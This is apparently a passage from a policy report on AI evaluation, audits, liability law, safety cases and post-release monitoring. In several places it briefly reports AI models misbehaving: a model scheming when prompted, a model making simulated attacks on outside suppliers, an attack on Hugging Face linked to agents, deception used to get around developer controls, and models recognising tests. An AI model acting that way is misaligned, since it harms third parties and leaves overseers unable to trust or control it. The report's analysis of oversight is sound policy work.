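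President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

| Rule | Duty on developers | What outsiders examine | Legal benefit of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Evaluate the most capable models and reduce systemic risks | The model, with exceptions, if the company signed the code | Following the code helps a company show that it complied with the Act |
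| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit from 2028 | The company's compliance and internal controls | None beyond avoiding penalties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None | Internal controls, if a developer has an audit | A court may weigh the audit as evidence |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises only | Internal controls | None |

### What a good result is worth in court

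California nearly gave developers of certified AI models much stronger legal protection. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the bill as giving civil immunity for harms caused by a model that an approved private body had certified. In the later drafts that CalMatters collected, certification was first an affirmative defence, which lets a developer defeat a claim even if its model caused the harm. It then became a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, which has neither provision, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

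Suppose a certified model deletes a hospital's records while running in a scaffold that the certifier never tested. Under the first version of the law, the developer could have used its certificate to defeat the hospital's claim. Under the second, the hospital would have had to prove that the developer was careless. Under the final law, the court can consider both a favourable audit and the fact that nobody tested that scaffold.

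The final version of SB 813 is closest to what an audit can support. But it gives developers little reason to pay for an audit that no law requires, whereas legal protection would have given them a strong reason to seek certification. A legislature could encourage audits without telling courts how much to trust the results, for example by making audits a condition of government contracts.

The EU Act offers a more limited benefit. Developers can use the code to show that they meet their duties, and once official European standards exist, developers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. Compliance does not by itself protect a developer if someone sues over harm.

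### Whether policy should rest on imperfect tests

Supporters of using today's tests argue that waiting for better ones would take too long. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to add a certain safeguard if a test finds a certain ability. He compares AI with nuclear power, where risk assessment covers a limited set of accidents that damage the reactor core. AI could cause many more kinds of harm, and there are no past cases from which to calculate how often the worst would happen. Karnofsky thinks mature methods could take decades, so he rejects both halting AI development and postponing all regulation until they exist. He wants companies to adopt rough commitments early and revise them often, as they do with their products. Policymakers would encourage this, and critics would check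 how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the questions they listed as open.

Revising rules after mistakes works best when people notice the mistakes quickly and can reverse them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. A company cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published, and a rare catastrophe may come without smaller failures to learn from. Companies can also weaken a commitment when they revise it. Karnofsky's argument is still a persuasive case for starting early, since a rough rule that adds safeguards after an alarming result protects people better than no rule.

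*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July for an American standards and testing body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. OpenAI also supported the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the House of Representatives that would require companies to embed outside evaluators. A standards body would have to start with today's flawed tests, but it could probably replace them faster than a legislature could amend a law.

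Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants companies to be required to fix the faults testers find, and clear rules about who is responsible for what, so that evaluation does not become a "checkbox exercise". She pointed to the limits of outside assessment in finance and aviation. In finance, for example, regulators let banks hold less capital against securities with high credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, and many top-rated mortgage securities then failed. In 2010, Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules.

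The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in 2024 against basing policy decisions on evaluations alone. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute's researchers found that developers could manipulate existing tests and that laboratory results did not give the full picture. The institute still wanted governments to invest in evaluation, support outside evaluators and develop tests for particular regulators, such as those in healthcare. It also wanted regulators to be able to block releases that appeared unsafe. This is compatible with much of Karnofsky's position, since both accept that a bad result can justify action.

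Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, is more worried about how test results affect politics. He compares the results to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. If a model schemes after testers prompt it to, people who already feared scheming see a dangerous ability, while sceptics see a model that did what it was asked. Readers can likewise treat the 60 attacks on outside suppliers in AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra as a serious warning or as the product of unclear instructions. Leicht thinks such disagreements make it hard to settle on the thresholds a law would need.

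Leicht also warns that governments and the public are getting used to ignoring alarming results. If companies keep publishing such results and releasing the models anyway, and nothing terrible happens, opponents of regulation can cite those releases to dismiss the next warning. When he wrote, no jurisdiction required a new model to achieve specific test results before release, and the Illinois and California laws do not require this either. Companies have sometimes acted voluntarily. Several added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results.

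Leicht suggests that each evaluation should lead to a recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to unrestricted release. Whoever makes it should also say whether the result concerns the present model or the direction of the technology, so that false alarms are easier to identify later. He also suggests paying more attention to propensity tests, because it is harder to object that the testers asked for the bad behaviour. That suggestion is less convincing now, because results are harder to interpret when models recognise such tests.

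Lawmakers can more safely use imperfect tests to add precautions than to remove them. If a law requires safeguards when a test finds a dangerous ability, and the test misses one, people are no worse off than without the law, provided nobody relaxes other precautions. But if a law lets companies drop safeguards after a clean result, a missed danger can leave people with less protection than they had before.

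### Results that carry their assumptions

The main remedy is to pass on a result together with the assumptions that support it. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify these assumptions. They say that if a developer can't do so, evaluators should still run the tests, but nobody should draw conclusions about the model's abilities beyond those specific tests. Developers could withhold an assumption from the public if publishing it would show criminals a new way to cause harm.

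To see how much a short summary can lose, consider "no evidence of significant uplift", a fair description of the main result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. A fuller version would be:

> In mid-2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a stocked laboratory for up to 156 hours on tasks that resemble building a virus. All had internet access and four hours of training in using models, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could use that year's leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 completed the core tasks, compared with five of the other 76. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so a fivefold increase is very unlikely but a doubling is possible. The result does not cover trained biologists, teams or newer models. It is valid only until the end of February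 2026, or until a clearly better model comes out, if that is sooner.

The expiry date is a judgement based on a suggestion by one of the trial's co-authors that researchers run such trials about twice a year. By that standard, the result had expired before Illinois passed its law.

A briefing slide has no room for a paragraph that long on every test, but one sentence can keep the most important limits: "In a 2025 trial, that year's models probably did not make novices five times as likely to complete virus-related laboratory work, but may have doubled their chances." If the slide instead reads "no evidence of significant uplift", a minister deciding whether to require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders could easily take that as a reason not to. The longer sentence doesn't give that reassurance, because it includes the possible doubling.

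### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. For an AI model, the main claim might be that a small criminal group could not use the model, through the developer's own interface, to break into well-defended firms. The developer would support this with evidence for smaller claims, for example that its filters block most requests for help with hacking, and that its testers were better at evading the filters than the criminals would be. A regulator could reject one claim, such as the one about the testers, and see which conclusions depended on it, which a single test score does not allow.

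In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases for training runs. These are harder to write than safety cases for finished models because the model does not exist yet. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind using evaluations to forecast whether future models will be dangerous. One is that precursor abilities will appear in time, which is as hard to show for training runs as in tests of existing plans. Two others are that developers are tracking everything that makes models more capable and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify the tracking assumption, but note that forecasters had no record of success in 2024.

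If the seven assumptions were independent, each would have to be about 99.3 per cent likely to give a regulator a 95 per cent chance that all of them held. Real assumptions overlap, so this is only a rough guide to how demanding such a case would be. A developer could make the case easier by covering only the period until the next test, or by arguing that the model could not escape or be stolen even if it were dangerous. The second argument has its own assumptions, as the supposedly isolated cybersecurity tests of 2026 showed.

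Safety cases can encourage over-trust. The company that wants to release the model usually writes the case, and its staff may look harder for supporting evidence than for mistakes. A long document full of numbers can look thorough even if it leaves out an important danger, and busy officials may read only the conclusion.

In 2006, a British military patrol aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had largely assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company could make a similar mistake by assuming that a new model is safe because earlier models caused no disaster.

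Regulators can reduce this risk by paying a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe, and by reading both teams' cases before deciding. They can also require the company to list, next to its main conclusion, the assumptions it could not justify. Neither measure helps with a danger that both teams overlook, so regulators also need to check an approved safety case against what happens after release.

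### Monitoring after release

The EU code asks signatories to monitor their models after release. In Illinois, developers will have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition of such incidents is narrow, and most of it requires death, injury or damage above $1 billion. Deception that a model uses to get around its developer's controls also counts if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit it.

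Many near misses would fall outside this definition, although they are often the best early evidence that an assumption was wrong. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would have counted. Even if it had, the 72 hours would probably have started only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, when OpenAI connected its agents with it. The law requires large developers to describe how they identify incidents but sets no minimum standard for how closely they must look for them.

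A stronger rule would link monitoring to the assumptions behind the release. For each assumption, the company would state what observation would disprove it, who would watch for that observation, and how they would respond. If the company assumed that a test machine had no internet access, it would stop the test upon detecting any outgoing connection. If it assumed that its filters blocked nearly all requests for help with weapons, it would restrict access and investigate when successful evasions rose. The rule would do little for models with published weights, because the developer cannot see how people use them.

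Monitoring can also create false confidence. Suppose one conversation in a million involves serious misuse. Reviewers who read 10,000 random conversations would have only a 1 per cent chance of seeing a case. An automated monitor that read every conversation, caught every case and wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. A regulator who hears that a company monitors its model should therefore ask what share of use the monitoring covers, how many alerts people investigate, and how often the monitor catches misuse that testers have planted.
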